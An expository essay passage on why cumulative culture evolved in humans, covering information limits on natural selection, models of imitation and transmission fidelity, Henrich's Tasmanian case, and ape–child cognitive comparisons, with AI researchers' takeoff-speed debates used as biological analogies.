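Hledík and colleagues proved a general limit. Evolution involves a good deal of luck, so they imagine rerunning the same stretch of it many times, with selection and without it. They define the information that selection has added as the difference between the two sets of outcomes. If selection strongly favours particular letters at *n* places in the genome, every rerun with selection ends with the same letters there, and selection has added 2*n* bits. At places not under selection, the letters vary between reruns as much as they would by chance, so selection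 has added nothing. If selection makes one letter only somewhat more likely than the others, it adds a fraction of a bit.

The limit is

Δ*D* ≤ *kN*⟨*C*⟩

Here Δ*D* is the information gained in one generation, in bits. *N* is the size of the population. *k* is the number of parents that selection helps to choose for each offspring: one in a species that reproduces asexually, and two in a sexual species where selection acts on both parents. *C* is the cost of selection, a measure of how unequally the members of a population reproduce, and the angle brackets mean that we take its average over all the states the population might be in. The cost is

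*C* = Σ *x<sub>g</sub>* *w<sub>g</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *w<sub>g</sub>*

where *x<sub>g</sub>* is the share of the population with genotype *g*, *w<sub>g</sub>* is the number of offspring that genotype can expect relative to the population's average, and the sum runs over all genotypes. If every genotype does equally well, every *w<sub>g</sub>* is 1, its logarithm is 0 and so is the cost. If only the fitter half of the population breeds, the cost is 1. If half the population leaves 12 percent more offspring than average and the other half 12 percent fewer, the cost is about 0.01.

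If selection has added one bit per generation to the human genome since the split, the total is 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes, about as much as the plain text of a long magazine article. With *k* = 2, a population of 10,000 and an average cost of 0.01, the formula gives a maximum of 2 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 200 bits per generation, or 48 million bits (6 megabytes) over the whole period. All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody knows the average cost of selection over 6 million years, and the second figure is an upper limit, so the amount selection actually added could be well below it.

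The ceiling is so high because it is proportional to population size. Older calculations, beginning with Motoo Kimura's in 1961, had limited the gain to the cost of selection itself, which in this example would be a hundredth of a bit per generation and 300 bytes in total. They assumed strong selection, which is wasteful. If only the carriers of one new mutation could reproduce, it would take over in a single generation, but most of the cost would go into speeding up its spread, which adds nothing to the final result. Weak selection only makes some variants more likely than others, and the same small differences in reproduction can do this at many places in the genome at once. In a simulation by Hledík and colleagues with 1,000 such places, selection added only 0.088 bits at each but 88 bits in total, and maintaining them cost about 0.001 per generation.

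Real evolution must fall well short of the ceiling, because some selection is strong, some only protects old information from new mutations, and some is undone when conditions change. The formula from Hledík and colleagues would allow selection to fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations, but they think this is unlikely to have happened. The human lineage has also had only about 18 million single-letter changes, most of them probably neutral, whereas 48 million bits would be enough to fix 24 million letters.

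Even 6 megabytes is less than 1 percent of what the genome could hold, so selection must have worked mostly by adjusting existing rules. All three main explanations are consistent with this, since a bigger brain, a greater readiness to copy others and an operation like Chomsky's merge might each need only a short addition to those rules.

The limit is more of a problem for the idea that genes adapted people to each new habitat. Humans settled most of the world outside Africa within about the last 60,000 years, or 2,400 generations. Selection would have added 300 bytes at one bit per generation, and only 60 kilobytes even at the illustrative ceiling. That is easily enough for genes for lighter skin or for digesting milk, but almost certainly not enough for separate inborn instructions for building kayaks in Greenland and avoiding toxic fish in Fiji.

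### What a person can take in

Zheng and Meister estimated how fast information passes through a whole person. An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second. Someone who memorises a scrambled Rubik's cube in five and a half seconds, then solves it blindfolded, takes in 65 bits while memorising, or about 12 a second. The fastest memorisers of shuffled cards reach about 18 bits a second, and the best memorisers of binary digits about 5. Speech is faster, at 39 bits a second, as is reading, at 28 to 45. All these rates are tiny compared with the billion or so bits that the eyes gather every second.

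At 10 bits a second, a person who never slept would take in about 6.3 billion bits in 20 years, very close to the most that a genome can hold, and less than 4 gigabytes in a century. Genes and experience thus have similar capacities, but their contents change at very different speeds. A Greenlandic baby adopted in Fiji would grow up knowing the local language and the local taboos on fish, whereas selection would need thousands of generations to add even a small fraction of that knowledge to the genome.

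These figures also suggest that experience supplies too little information to fill in the wiring that genes leave unspecified. Zheng and Meister estimate that recording the strength of every connection in a brain would take about 50 terabytes. Genes and a century of experience together supply about 5 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth of that. They infer that the brain has plenty of room to store information inefficiently, using many connections to hold one memory.

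Some doubt that 10 bits a second covers everything a brain learns. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking might show much higher rates. Zheng and Meister had tried to answer such doubts with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems adapted to a world in which lines covered only 40 of the usual 180 degrees of orientation, and learning this takes log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about 2 bits. The example is a good answer for general facts about how the world looks, but it is less convincing for manual skills such as chipping a stone blade, where a learner adjusts many muscles over thousands of attempts and could not put most of the result into words.

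People remember a small part of what they take in. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimate that the average English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits about the language, or nearly 2,000 bits a day for 18 years. A person taking in 10 bits a second would receive about 450 times as much over the same years. Still, the language alone, which every child in an English-speaking village learns before adulthood, amounts to about fifty times the 30 kilobytes that selection would have added since the split at one bit per generation. It is also about a quarter of the 6-megabyte ceiling.

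Some bits matter much more than others. Most of those 12.5 million bits concern the meanings of words, and a speaker could lose thousands of them without much trouble, while changing a single DNA letter in *ARHGAP11B* affects the growth of the whole cortex. Mollica and Piantadosi also found that very little of the information was about syntax, even on their most generous assumptions. This is consistent with Chomsky's theory, which requires only one small inborn operation, but also with his opponents' view, since a child with so little syntax to learn may not need inborn help with it.

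### Pope's two loops

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope uses a calculation of this kind to explain why human abilities suddenly began to grow much faster than evolution could have improved them. He argues that the human case is no evidence of how suddenly AI will advance, but the first half of his argument is about biology.

Pope starts from the premise that an animal's learning normally dies with it, so only natural selection, the outer optimiser, carries anything from one generation to the next. But each human generation passes on part of what it has learned, so the products of the learning brain, the inner optimiser, begin to build up.

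Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, compared with one for selection. If only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns becomes a lasting part of human culture, that is still about 120,000 updates for each step of selection. Pope concludes that culture advances around 100,000 times faster than genes. On this account, brains had always learned at an enormous rate but almost all of that learning had been lost, so human abilities could grow rapidly without a sudden improvement in brains.

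Updates can carry very different amounts of information, however. One step of selection, as Pope counts it, acts on whole genomes across a whole population and could add up to 200 bits in the example above, while a brain may update itself for hours without learning anything worth keeping. Pope thinks the average brain update is probably worth more than a step of selection, but gives no measurement. To redo the sum in bits, we can use Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second. Over twenty years that comes to 6.3 billion bits, and one part in 10,000 of that is 630,000. Culture would then be 630,000 times faster than genes that gain one bit per generation, and about 3,000 times faster than genes that gain 200. This counts only one brain, so the advantage would be greater if different people learned different things.

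Pope's conclusion that culture can be much faster therefore still holds after the conversion, but the size of the advantage depends on the share that persists, which Pope assumes. That share can't have been anywhere near one in 10,000 for most of human prehistory. Stone tools barely changed for nearly two million years, or about 100,000 generations at Pope's generation length. If each generation had added 630,000 bits, the toolmakers would have accumulated nearly 8 gigabytes of knowledge, twice what a person could take in over a century without sleep. Their brains were presumably updating as much as Pope supposes, yet they added almost nothing that archaeologists can detect.

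The calculation also blurs the difference between knowledge that lasts and knowledge that is new. Children who learn English acquire millions of bits, nearly all of which will still be in use after they die, but their parents already knew them. The language itself grows by perhaps a few hundred words each generation. For culture to advance, people have to discover something and also pass it on. A reader similarly argued in a comment on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the rapid growth of human abilities depended on the capacity to create useful knowledge as well as transmit it.

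### What other animals already pass on

Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, objected to the biology. Animals pass on more than their genes in many ways. Parents teach their young or let them watch. Mothers transmit hormones that prepare the young for conditions outside, as well as helpful microbes. Beavers leave dams behind. Kulveit argues that passing on what one has learned is so useful that evolution has repeatedly found ways to do it. If any species that did so gained hugely from it, other species should have built civilisations long ago.

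Kulveit offers mirror neurons as evidence that the channel was already wide. These brain cells fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, and they make up about 10 percent of the neurons in certain parts of the monkey cortex. Kulveit thinks they serve imitation, but neuroscientists dispute this. The cells might equally be a by-product of the monkey often watching its own hands, and macaques, the monkeys in which researchers discovered them, are poor imitators. Mirror neurons are therefore weak evidence that apes or early humans could copy complicated skills. The objection does not depend on them, though, because wild chimpanzees learn from one another, whatever the mechanism.

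Kulveit suspects that the decisive event was the start of cultural evolution. Ideas and techniques spread from brain to brain, vary and compete, which makes culture a second evolutionary search, much faster than the genetic one. A process like this can start abruptly after a small change. For example, a virus that would have died out causes an epidemic if the average number of people each infected person infects rises from slightly below one to slightly above it.

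To show that a lack of capacity may not have been the obstacle, Kulveit imagines a world in which anyone who repeats one exact string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises their fitness by 50 percent. At 10 bits a second, learning the string from someone who knew it would take 13 seconds. But there are about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible strings, so even a species with excellent memories and devoted teachers could go indefinitely without finding the right one. Once one individual found it, others could quickly learn it without any increase in how much information they could pass on.

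Jacob Cannell replied to Kulveit that none of the channels animals use to pass on information can carry much general knowledge about the world without symbolic language. A beaver's offspring inherit a dam, but not an explanation of how water behaves that would help them with some other problem. Kulveit accepted that language might have been the key and argued that this supported the objection. An old telephone line carries far more information with a modem at each end, although the wire is the same. If language worked like the modem, the code changed, and the change could have been sudden.

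Pope answered that animals do have channels for passing on what they learn, but that these are saturated. Lion cubs that learn to hunt from their mothers are better off than cubs that must work it out alone, but each generation learns roughly what the last one did. The advantage that teaching adds to their genes therefore stays fixed, while in humans it keeps growing. Kulveit doubted that the animal channels were full and thought it more likely that passing on more would bring the animals no net benefit.

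A third possibility is that animals lose knowledge as fast as they discover it. Suppose each generation discovers 1,000 bits and loses half of what it inherited. Its stock of knowledge will stop growing at 2,000 bits, where losses equal discoveries. If it loses only 1 percent, the stock will grow to 100,000 bits. Observers would see a plateau in both cases, even though nothing limits how much parents can pass on. A species could move from the lower plateau to the higher one just by copying more accurately. Pope would be right that the animals' knowledge had stopped growing, even though, as Kulveit says, the channel was not full.

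A commenter in the same online discussion imagined a species that could pass everything its members learned to their offspring, perfectly and forever. The commenter guessed that meerkats with this ability would live much as they do now, but be about 30 percent better at it. They would remember every burrow and every scorpion, but they would not combine what they knew into anything like farming. If that is right, each species has a "knowledge ceiling" that depends on what its brain can do with knowledge from others, and being able to pass on more knowledge would have done little for our ancestors until their own ceiling was high enough. To find a chimpanzee's ceiling, someone has to give a chimpanzee human knowledge and see what it does with it, because adding up bits of information does not measure what a brain can do with them.

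## Models of why cultures that accumulate are rare

Many animals learn from one another, so natural selection has had plenty of opportunities to produce knowledge that builds up over generations. *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) cites a review that lists 97 examples of such learning in foraging alone, among animals as different as baboons, sparrows, lizards and fish. Young rats, for instance, come to prefer a food after smelling it on another rat's fur, but they could have found out for themselves that the food was good. With few exceptions, such as the song dialects of birds, animal traditions consist of things that individuals can learn alone.

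Cultures that accumulate are rare partly because many animals don't copy what others do. A young monkey that follows its mother ends up where certain foods are common, and it learns by itself to eat them. Biologists call this local enhancement. In Boyd and Richerson's example, a hominin who discovered how to strike flakes from a stone would draw companions to the right stones, and some of them might make the same discovery. If one of them found a way to make a better flake, the improvement wouldn't spread this way, because everyone else would still have to learn toolmaking on their own. It could spread only through *observational learning*, in which the learner copies the action it sees.

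Intelligence and group living don't seem to produce observational learning automatically. Capuchin monkeys use tools, live together and can master very demanding tasks in captivity, yet the laboratory evidence in 1996 suggested that they did not learn by observation. Boyd and Richerson therefore treat observational learning as a special capacity that has disadvantages, and asked when selection would favour it despite them.

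### Nothing yet worth copying

In the simpler of their two models, animals can acquire one useful skill, worth *D* in survival and offspring. An animal working alone acquires it with probability δ. Imitators first watch *n* members of the previous generation and copy the skill if any of them has it. Otherwise they try to work it out for themselves. In each generation the environment changes with probability γ, which makes the old skill useless. Learning alone costs *C<sub>I</sub>*, copying costs *C<sub>S</sub>*, and being able to copy at all costs *K*. A few imitators among solitary learners will multiply if

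[1 − (1 − δ)<sup>*n*</sup>] (1 − γ) [*D*(1 − δ) + *C<sub>I</sub>* − *C<sub>S</sub>*] > *K*

The first bracket is the chance that an imitator sees at least one skilled animal, the next term is the chance that the skill is still useful, and the last bracket is what the imitator gains by copying instead of working alone. Once imitators are common, the skill has had many generations to spread, so the first bracket changes. If each imitator watches one animal, that bracket becomes δ / [γ + (1 − γ)δ].

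Suppose that one solitary learner in twenty acquires the skill, that the environment changes once in a hundred generations, and that learning reduces fitness by the same amount whether an animal learns alone or by imitation. An early imitator who watches one animal has a 5 percent chance of seeing the skill, so the capacity to imitate spreads only if having it reduces fitness by less than 4.7 percent of the skill's benefit. In a population of imitators the chance is 84 percent, and the capacity persists if the reduction is at most 79 percent of that benefit. A capacity that reduced fitness by 20 percent of the benefit would therefore persist where it was already common but could not spread when rare.

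Nothing accumulates in this model, because individuals can discover the skill alone. In the second model, behaviour improves by degrees. Each animal starts from what it inherits or copies, then moves a small part of the way towards the best possible behaviour. The outcome is much the same. When imitators are rare, an imitator gains only what one lifetime of practice can add, but when they are common, it starts close to the best behaviour. Boyd and Richerson call the obstacle an "adaptive valley". To benefit from accumulation, a species would have to pass through a stage at which the drawbacks of being able to imitate outweigh the benefits.

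The valley is shallower for animals that can watch many others. With ten animals to watch instead of one, the capacity in the example could spread despite a disadvantage of up to 38 percent. Raw intelligence also helps, because more animals then discover skills worth copying. If half of all solitary learners acquired the skill, the capacity could spread despite a 25 percent disadvantage, even with only one animal to watch. But if only one animal in a thousand discovers the skill, the limit is 1 percent even with ten neighbours, so the valley is deepest for the difficult skills that make culture most valuable.

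Boyd and Richerson conclude that the capacity for cumulative culture probably began as a side effect of something else. To copy an action usefully, an animal may need to understand what another is trying to do. This understanding could have evolved because it helps an animal predict its companions' behaviour, and selection could later have refined it for copying. *The Pleistocene and the Origins of Human Culture* (1998) adds that simple social learning, which is beneficial from the start, may have made it easier for this capacity to evolve.

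Andersson and Czárán (2023), in *The transition from animal to human culture*, propose a way around the valley. They point out that if an animal copies badly, it usually does better to find its own solution, which will also suit its circumstances better. In their simulation, no individual needs to copy know-how faithfully. Communities of hominins hold collections of simple traditions, such as ways of finding carcasses and breaking open bones, and a community sometimes splits roughly in half. Each half keeps much the same mixture of traditions, so a combination that feeds its members well spreads as communities multiply. Complicated systems of simple practices built up this way. However, Andersson and Czárán built both the splitting and a strict separation between communities into the simulation, so their result shows only that hominins could have taken this route.

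The argument about the valley also depends on *K*, the cost of the ability to imitate, which is very hard to measure. If *K* is close to zero, there is no valley to cross. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) suggests a different obstacle, that accurate copying evolves only where learning alone is costly and infrequent, and persists better where skills are simple and problems are easy. One would not expect complex tools such as kayaks to develop under those conditions.

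### Small gains in copying

Once animals can copy, how long a skill lasts depends on copying fidelity, the probability *p* that each learner copies it successfully. A skill that passes down a single line of learners lasts 1/(1 − *p*) steps on average, counting the step at which it fails. The average is 10 steps at 90 percent fidelity, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent, but an improvement from 50 to 55 percent raises it only from 2 steps to about 2.2. A small gain in copying ability therefore matters most in a species that already copies well.

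There is also a threshold when a teacher has several learners, as in Kulveit's virus example. If every skilled person has two apprentices, ten masters leave nine successors when 45 percent of apprentices master the skill and eleven when 55 percent do.

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated groups that gain and lose skills. Each group starts with two of ten possible simple skills. At every step it invents another of the ten, combines two skills it already has, modifies one or loses one. A combination is about as useful as the better of its two parts, and groups tend to lose their least useful skills first. They ran each simulation for 5,000 steps and varied how often each kind of event happened.

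When more than half of all events were losses, the groups had little culture and sometimes none. At exactly half, some culture accumulated. When losses fell to 40 percent, the number, complexity and usefulness of the skills all rose sharply. By itself, the loss rate explained 75 percent of the variation in how cumulative the cultures were, and the combination rate explained 30 percent. The rate at which groups invented entirely new skills had no significant effect.

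The threshold at one half follows from how Lewis and Laland set up the simulation. Nearly every event adds a skill or removes one, so the total can keep growing only if additions outnumber losses. If 40 percent of events are losses, a group gains up to 0.2 skills per event on average, or 1,000 over the run. At 60 percent, the total keeps falling back towards zero. The loss rate is a share of events, so the result doesn't mean that an animal must copy correctly half the time. Lewis and Laland note that nobody had estimated typical copying fidelity in any species.

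Their finding that loss matters most is more secure, because it held when they let the four rates vary independently. But it is weak evidence against the raw-intelligence view. The simulation assumes that no one can invent a complex skill from scratch, and combining two skills into a better one may take the kind of reasoning Pinker has in mind.

### How many others there are to learn from

Copying can lose something almost every time and still lead to progress, provided that enough people are trying. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, imagines a population in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most end up worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the next generation's model. The average skill then changes by

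Δ*z̄* = −α + β(ε + ln *N*)

Here *z̄* is the average skill and Δ*z̄* is its change over one generation. α is the amount by which a typical copy falls short of the original, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn. β measures how widely copies vary, ε is a constant of about 0.577, and ln *N* is the natural logarithm of the number of people who learn from one another. Shortfalls drag the average down. Variation pushes it up, and more so in a large population, where somebody is likelier to get lucky. The two effects balance when

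*N* = *e*<sup>α/β − ε</sup>

For a skill whose α is eight times β, the critical size is *e*<sup>7.423</sup>, or about 1,670 learners. With 4,000 learners, average skill rises by 0.87β per generation, and with 800 it falls by 0.74β. If α is only seven times β, the critical size drops to about 620. The critical size grows exponentially with the ratio of α to β, so making the typical shortfall one-eighth smaller cuts the number of people needed by nearly two-thirds.

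Under the equation, two species with the same copying ability could also end up with very different cultures. *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports that a male chimpanzee may see about 20 adult males use tools in his lifetime, while a hunter-gatherer sees more than 300. If α is five times β, the critical size is 83, so the skill would decay among the chimpanzees and improve among the hunter-gatherers. Migliano and Vinicius do think chimpanzees copy imprecisely, but they attribute this mainly to dominance hierarchies, which keep learners at a distance from skilled animals, and not to any mental limit.

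In Henrich's equation, skill rises without limit in a large enough population, although a richer culture presumably takes longer to learn. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, notes that British mathematics students reach master's level without learning anything discovered after about 1900. To account for the longer learning, he made the shortfall grow in proportion to the skill already accumulated. Skill then stops rising at a ceiling, where the losses from learning a complicated skill cancel the gains from lucky improvements. The ceiling rises with the logarithm of the number of learners (ln *N*), so going from 1,000 learners to 4,000 raises it by only 19 percent.

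### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Mainlanders 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net.

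Some of the difference seems to come from Tasmanians losing tools and practices they once had. They were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago, and none after about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and early European visitors reported that Tasmanians refused fish with disgust. Everett Bassett has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, but Henrich points out that seal bones continue in the later layers, after the fish bones disappear. Stone tools, meanwhile, became somewhat finer.

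Henrich estimates that of some 4,000 Tasmanians, 800 to 1,000 would have been learning any given skill from one another. That is too few for the harder skill in the example above but enough for the easier one, which would fit the loss of bone tools and the improvement in stone ones. He assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities. He also doubts that the tools had stopped being worth making, because foragers in colder Tierra del Fuego used bows, nets, barbed fishing spears and sewn canoes. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. However, the fit depends on the values of α and β, which are invented in the example. Henrich hoped that experiments would supply real ones.

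Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both Henrich's account of Tasmanian history and his proposed mechanism. They say bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and these are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians wove baskets, threaded shell necklaces and built bark canoes, all of which are harder. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women sometimes had to pull along as they swam. But the criticism based on bone points is strong, because Henrich's model predicts that a population will lose its hardest skills first.

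The objection to the mechanism is that people in small societies seem to learn mostly from their parents, not from the best performer. In simulations by Vaesen and colleagues, population size makes no difference if everyone copies a parent. In earlier simulations by Vaesen, it makes no difference if everyone copies the most common behaviour. Henrich had partly anticipated this objection. In his equation, if people copy the expert some of the time and their parents otherwise, change is slower but the critical population size is the same. The mechanism fails only if nobody looks beyond the family for a better example. Vaesen and colleagues add that a shrinking group could maintain its skills by practising longer.

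They also reviewed eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible influence on the complexity of a society's culture. Two found an effect of population size, one among 10 societies in Oceania and the other among 45 small food-producing societies. The other six found none, and in four of these only the riskiness of the environment mattered. This is fairly good evidence that population size is not the main reason one human society has more complicated tools than another. It is weaker evidence that population size has no effect, since under Mesoudi's version of the equation the effect of even a fourfold difference in population would be easy to miss in a few dozen societies. But with an effect that weak, the gap between 24 tools and several hundred would be hard to explain by population size, since a network of 100,000 learners should have only about two-thirds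 more culture than one of 800.

The difference between humans and chimpanzees depends less on how many people live on an island than on how many skilled individuals a learner can watch closely. None of the eight studies compared species, so the criticism doesn't apply to this part of the idea.

### Brains and cultures that enlarge each other

Henrich's equation treats the brain as fixed while culture changes. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) lets both evolve. In its simulations, a larger brain is a disadvantage in itself, but it can hold more of the knowledge that helps individuals survive. They work out this knowledge alone or learn it from others. When others know a great deal, a brain that can hold more is a greater advantage, and a population with larger brains can in turn know more. Under a narrow range of conditions, which include accurate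 copying, brain size and cultural knowledge keep increasing, each driving the other.

If each unit of brain growth allows enough extra culture to favour another *g* units, this feedback turns one initial unit of growth into a total of 1/(1 − *g*), the same formula as for the survival of a skill. The total is 2 units if *g* is 0.5 and 10 if *g* is 0.9. If *g* reaches 1, growth continues until something else stops it, such as the brain's energy needs. Two ape lineages that differed only slightly in *g* could therefore end up with very different brains.

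In *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, Markov and Markov (2020) found a similar runaway in a separate simulation of a social species that occasionally invents useful but mentally demanding behaviours. The runaway was more likely when some behaviours benefited the individual and others benefited the group.

The simulations show that the process is possible, but its main links are assumptions. Muthukrishna and colleagues assume that a bigger brain holds more knowledge and that knowledge improves survival. If so, culture will favour bigger brains wherever the added knowledge improves survival more than the bigger brain reduces it. A simulation in which bigger brains mainly improved reasoning could also produce brain growth. The feedback does explain how a small initial difference could become a large one without any single dramatic mutation.

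### Christiano's claim and Ngo's three reasons

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a related conclusion without a formal model in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), a post about the pace of AI progress. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020) quotes the biological part at length. Christiano claims that chimpanzee evolution was not primarily selecting for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. A chimpanzee's success depends on other things, such as finding fruit and managing rivals. Since selection had hardly acted on these abilities, fairly simple changes might have improved them enormously. When circumstances changed and the abilities became useful, progress would have looked sudden.

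Christiano adds that selection does not favor a trait because it will help an animal's distant descendants, and that it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know. Boyd and Richerson's valley is a precise version of the first point. Imitators would all be better off in a population of imitators, but the first ones bear the burden of a capacity that brings them almost no benefit.

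Ngo, also an AI researcher, asks why other animals lack advanced cultural skills, by which he means language, imitation and teaching. He offers three possible explanations and gives very rough odds that each is the most important:

- such skills are not very useful to a species whose general mental and social abilities are below the human level (40 percent);
- they would be useful, but selection does not directly favour them (45 percent);
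- they are too complex for such a species to acquire (15 percent).

Ngo cites Lewis and Laland's work to support the idea that the skills are not useful enough. If better memory and attention reduce copying errors, culture could suddenly become worthwhile once those abilities pass a certain level. But if accurate copying is a separate skill that chimpanzees could have evolved with the brains they had, the model doesn't explain why selection never improved it. Henrich's equation more clearly supports the idea that the skills are not useful enough, although animals may lack access to other skilled individuals rather than intelligence. The cultural brain simulations support it too, because in them the benefits of knowledge have to outweigh the disadvantages of the brain needed to hold it.

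Boyd and Richerson's result is the best support for the view that selection did not favour the skills. Ngo reasonably objects that many animals have evolved altruism despite similar obstacles, often by starting among relatives, and that language might have begun in the same way. We can test this roughly in Boyd and Richerson's model by having young imitators watch their mothers instead of random animals. While the capacity is rare, a young imitator's mother is also an imitator about half the time, far more often than a random animal would be. With the same numbers as in the first example, this raises the largest fitness penalty at which the capacity can spread from 4.7 to about 9 percent, which makes the valley shallower but does not remove it.

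None of the models tests whether the skills are too complex, because each represents the ability to copy as a number that evolution can increase gradually. Ngo's example of a possibly complex skill is how human infants learn language, which may have needed a lot of prior selection for general abilities. Andersson and Czárán's remark that faithful copying doesn't work at all until many pieces are in place also suggests that the skills may be too complex. If so, 15 percent may be too low.

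A commenter on Ngo's post objected that simple changes must have made chimpanzee-like animals better at culture, since otherwise humans would not exist. Ngo asked in reply whether about 100,000 years of moderate selection for culture alone, with no increase in brain size or social skill, would have been enough. He also imagined breeding monkeys for whatever seemed to bring them closer to a technological civilisation. On Christiano's view, the monkeys should improve much more steadily than our ancestors did. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking they would make little visible progress for a long time and then advance abruptly, much as humans did.

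## Apes and children given the same tests

Models can show how reasoning or copying might have improved, but finding out which of them did requires testing living apes and people. The largest such comparison, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007), tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on 16 tasks.

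Herrmann and colleagues wanted to choose between two hypotheses. One, a version of the raw-intelligence view, is that larger brains make memory, learning and inference more efficient in general. If so, children should beat apes by about the same margin at everything. The other, which they call the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, is that humans evolved special skills for learning from other people, communicating with them and understanding what they have in mind. These skills develop early, and children use them to acquire most other human abilities from the people around them. If this hypothesis is right, there should be an age at which children are no better than apes at tasks involving objects but already much better at social tasks. The researchers looked for this pattern in children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but had had no schooling.

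The chimpanzees, aged 3 to 21, lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and the orangutans, aged 3 to 10, lived at a care centre in Indonesia. No child or ape had seen the tasks before. Each took the whole battery of tests with one human tester, which took three to five hours over several days. The table shows the percentage of trials each group got right. The first ten tasks concern objects and the last six concern people.

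| Task | What the child or ape had to do | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial memory | Remember where the tester hid rewards | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Object permanence | Follow a reward as it moves out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Rotation | Find a reward after the tray turns | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Transposition | Find a reward after the cups swap places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Relative numbers | Choose the larger of two amounts | 71 | 66 | 64 |
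| Addition numbers | Choose the larger amount after an addition | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Noise | Use the rattle of a shaken cup to find a reward | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Shape | Notice the bump a hidden reward makes | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Tool use | Rake in a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Tool properties | Choose a tool that works over one that doesn't | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| Social learning | Solve a problem the way the tester just did | 86 | 10 | 7 |
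| Comprehension | Use the tester's look or gesture to find a reward | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Pointing cups | Show the tester where a reward is | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Attentional state | Gesture where the tester can see it | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| Gaze following | Look where the tester is looking | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Intentions | Work out which cup the tester is trying to open | 85 | 59 | 56 |

On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68 percent, and the orangutans 59. On the social tasks, the children averaged 74 percent, the chimpanzees 36 and the orangutans 33. Herrmann and colleagues rejected the idea that humans had gained general intelligence uniformly, because the children should then have led by similar margins on both sets of tasks. They think two-year-olds understand objects about as well as our common ancestor with chimpanzees did, but already understand people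 in a distinctively human way.

Two short tasks account for much of the contrast. The averages weight three groups of tasks equally, so social learning, with only three trials, makes up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 points to 20. Tool use was a single trial, in which the chimpanzees, who averaged ten years old, did three times as well as the toddlers. Without that trial, the children would have led on the physical tasks too, by 73 percent to 67.

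Guessing also makes the gap look smaller, because an animal that understands nothing will still pick the right one of two cups half the time. If we assume that each subject either knew the answer or guessed, a score of *s* means it knew the answer on 2*s* − 1 of the trials. By this calculation, the children knew the answer on 70 percent of the rattling-cup trials and the chimpanzees on 22 percent. The figures are 68 and 26 percent for understanding the tester's looks and gestures, and 70 and 18 percent for understanding the tester's intentions. The children were therefore about as far ahead at using a noise to find hidden food as at using a gesture.

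Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the children did better at most of the causal tasks. They allow that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, of which other people's thoughts are one kind, although they suspect that this ability first evolved for dealing with people. This is much closer to Pinker's theory, in which humans succeed by reasoning about how things work. Still, children at this age were not better at everything, since they did no better than chimpanzees at comparing amounts or keeping track of moving cups.

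### The human tester

In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, a letter to *Science*, de Waal, Boesch, Horner and Whiten (2008) objected that the apes, unlike the children, had to deal with another species during the tests. This would hardly matter when the problem was a stick or a cup, but it could have lowered the apes' scores in the social half of the battery, where they did badly. The children also heard spoken instructions and sat with a parent, who might have given unintended hints. Apes do learn from watching other apes, or people they have bonded with.

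In a response published alongside the letter from de Waal and colleagues, Herrmann and colleagues replied that parents and instructions were present for both kinds of task, so they could not explain why the apes fell behind mainly on the social ones. Another possible explanation was that the testers were human. Where possible, however, Herrmann and colleagues had chosen social tasks on which earlier research had found little difference between human and ape partners. They had also measured how each subject reacted to strange people and objects. The children were shyer than the apes, and boldness did not predict social scores. The only study that had directly compared human and ape demonstrators found no difference in how well apes learned.

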